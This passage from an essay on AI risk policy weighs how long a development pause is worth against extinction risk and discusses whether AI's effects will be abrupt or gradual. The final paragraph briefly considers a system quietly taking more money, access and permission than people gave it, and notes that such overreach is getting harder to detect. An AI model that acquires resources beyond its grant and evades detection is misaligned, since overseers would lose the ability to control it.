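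The pause probably delayed AI's benefits by only about two or three days, so even a small reduction in risk could justify it. On Jones's earlier figures, assuming AI would halve the death rate, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points. A three-day delay has to lower it by only about 0.005 points, or 1 in 20,000. Six weeks of extra work on security and alignment might well do that.

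Amodei calls a six-week pause "very substantial" for a company in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A pause can therefore seriously set back the company that makes it even when it does the world little harm, which is a reason for governments to require it of everyone.

Longer delays are harder to justify. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland wants many more years. On the same figures from Jones, a ten-year delay would be justified only if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 6 percentage points. Someone who puts the total risk at 1 percent should reject such a delay, but someone who puts it at 20 percent might accept it.

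### Whether the change will be abrupt

Many researchers doubt that AI will transform the world this quickly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that its effects will spread over decades, as those of electricity did. After AI methods improve, companies still have to turn them into useful products, and other organisations have to change how they work. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electricity, because their owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous.

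If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI's effects will be gradual, the climate comparison fits much better. The choice of discount rate matters again, since a loss forty years away is worth about six times as much today at 1.4 percent as at 6 percent. People also have time to learn from smaller failures and grow richer before they face larger ones. This is close to the slow scenario, in which waiting worked, so the sequencing objection is weaker. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means preparing to limit and repair harm, and they oppose drastic restrictions on who can build AI.

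The evidence from late 2026 partly supports them. AI has improved rapidly but economic growth still looks ordinary, as they would expect if adoption is slow. METR's estimate mostly concerns tasks with clear answers, and real work is often messier. But AI companies can use a new model in their own research almost as soon as they have built it, so slow adoption elsewhere does little to delay that research. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

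The wealth AI creates may also depend more on wide adoption than the danger does. AI can make the whole world rich only if hospitals, builders and farms use it, but a system might be dangerous even if only the company that built it uses it. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the economy and wrong about the danger, the danger could arrive decades before the wealth, which is a worse order than in the fast scenario. They would reply that a system needs money, access and permission to do great harm, and that people can withhold all three. This is a good answer as long as people can tell when a system is taking more than they gave it, but the UK institute's results suggest that this is becoming harder to detect.
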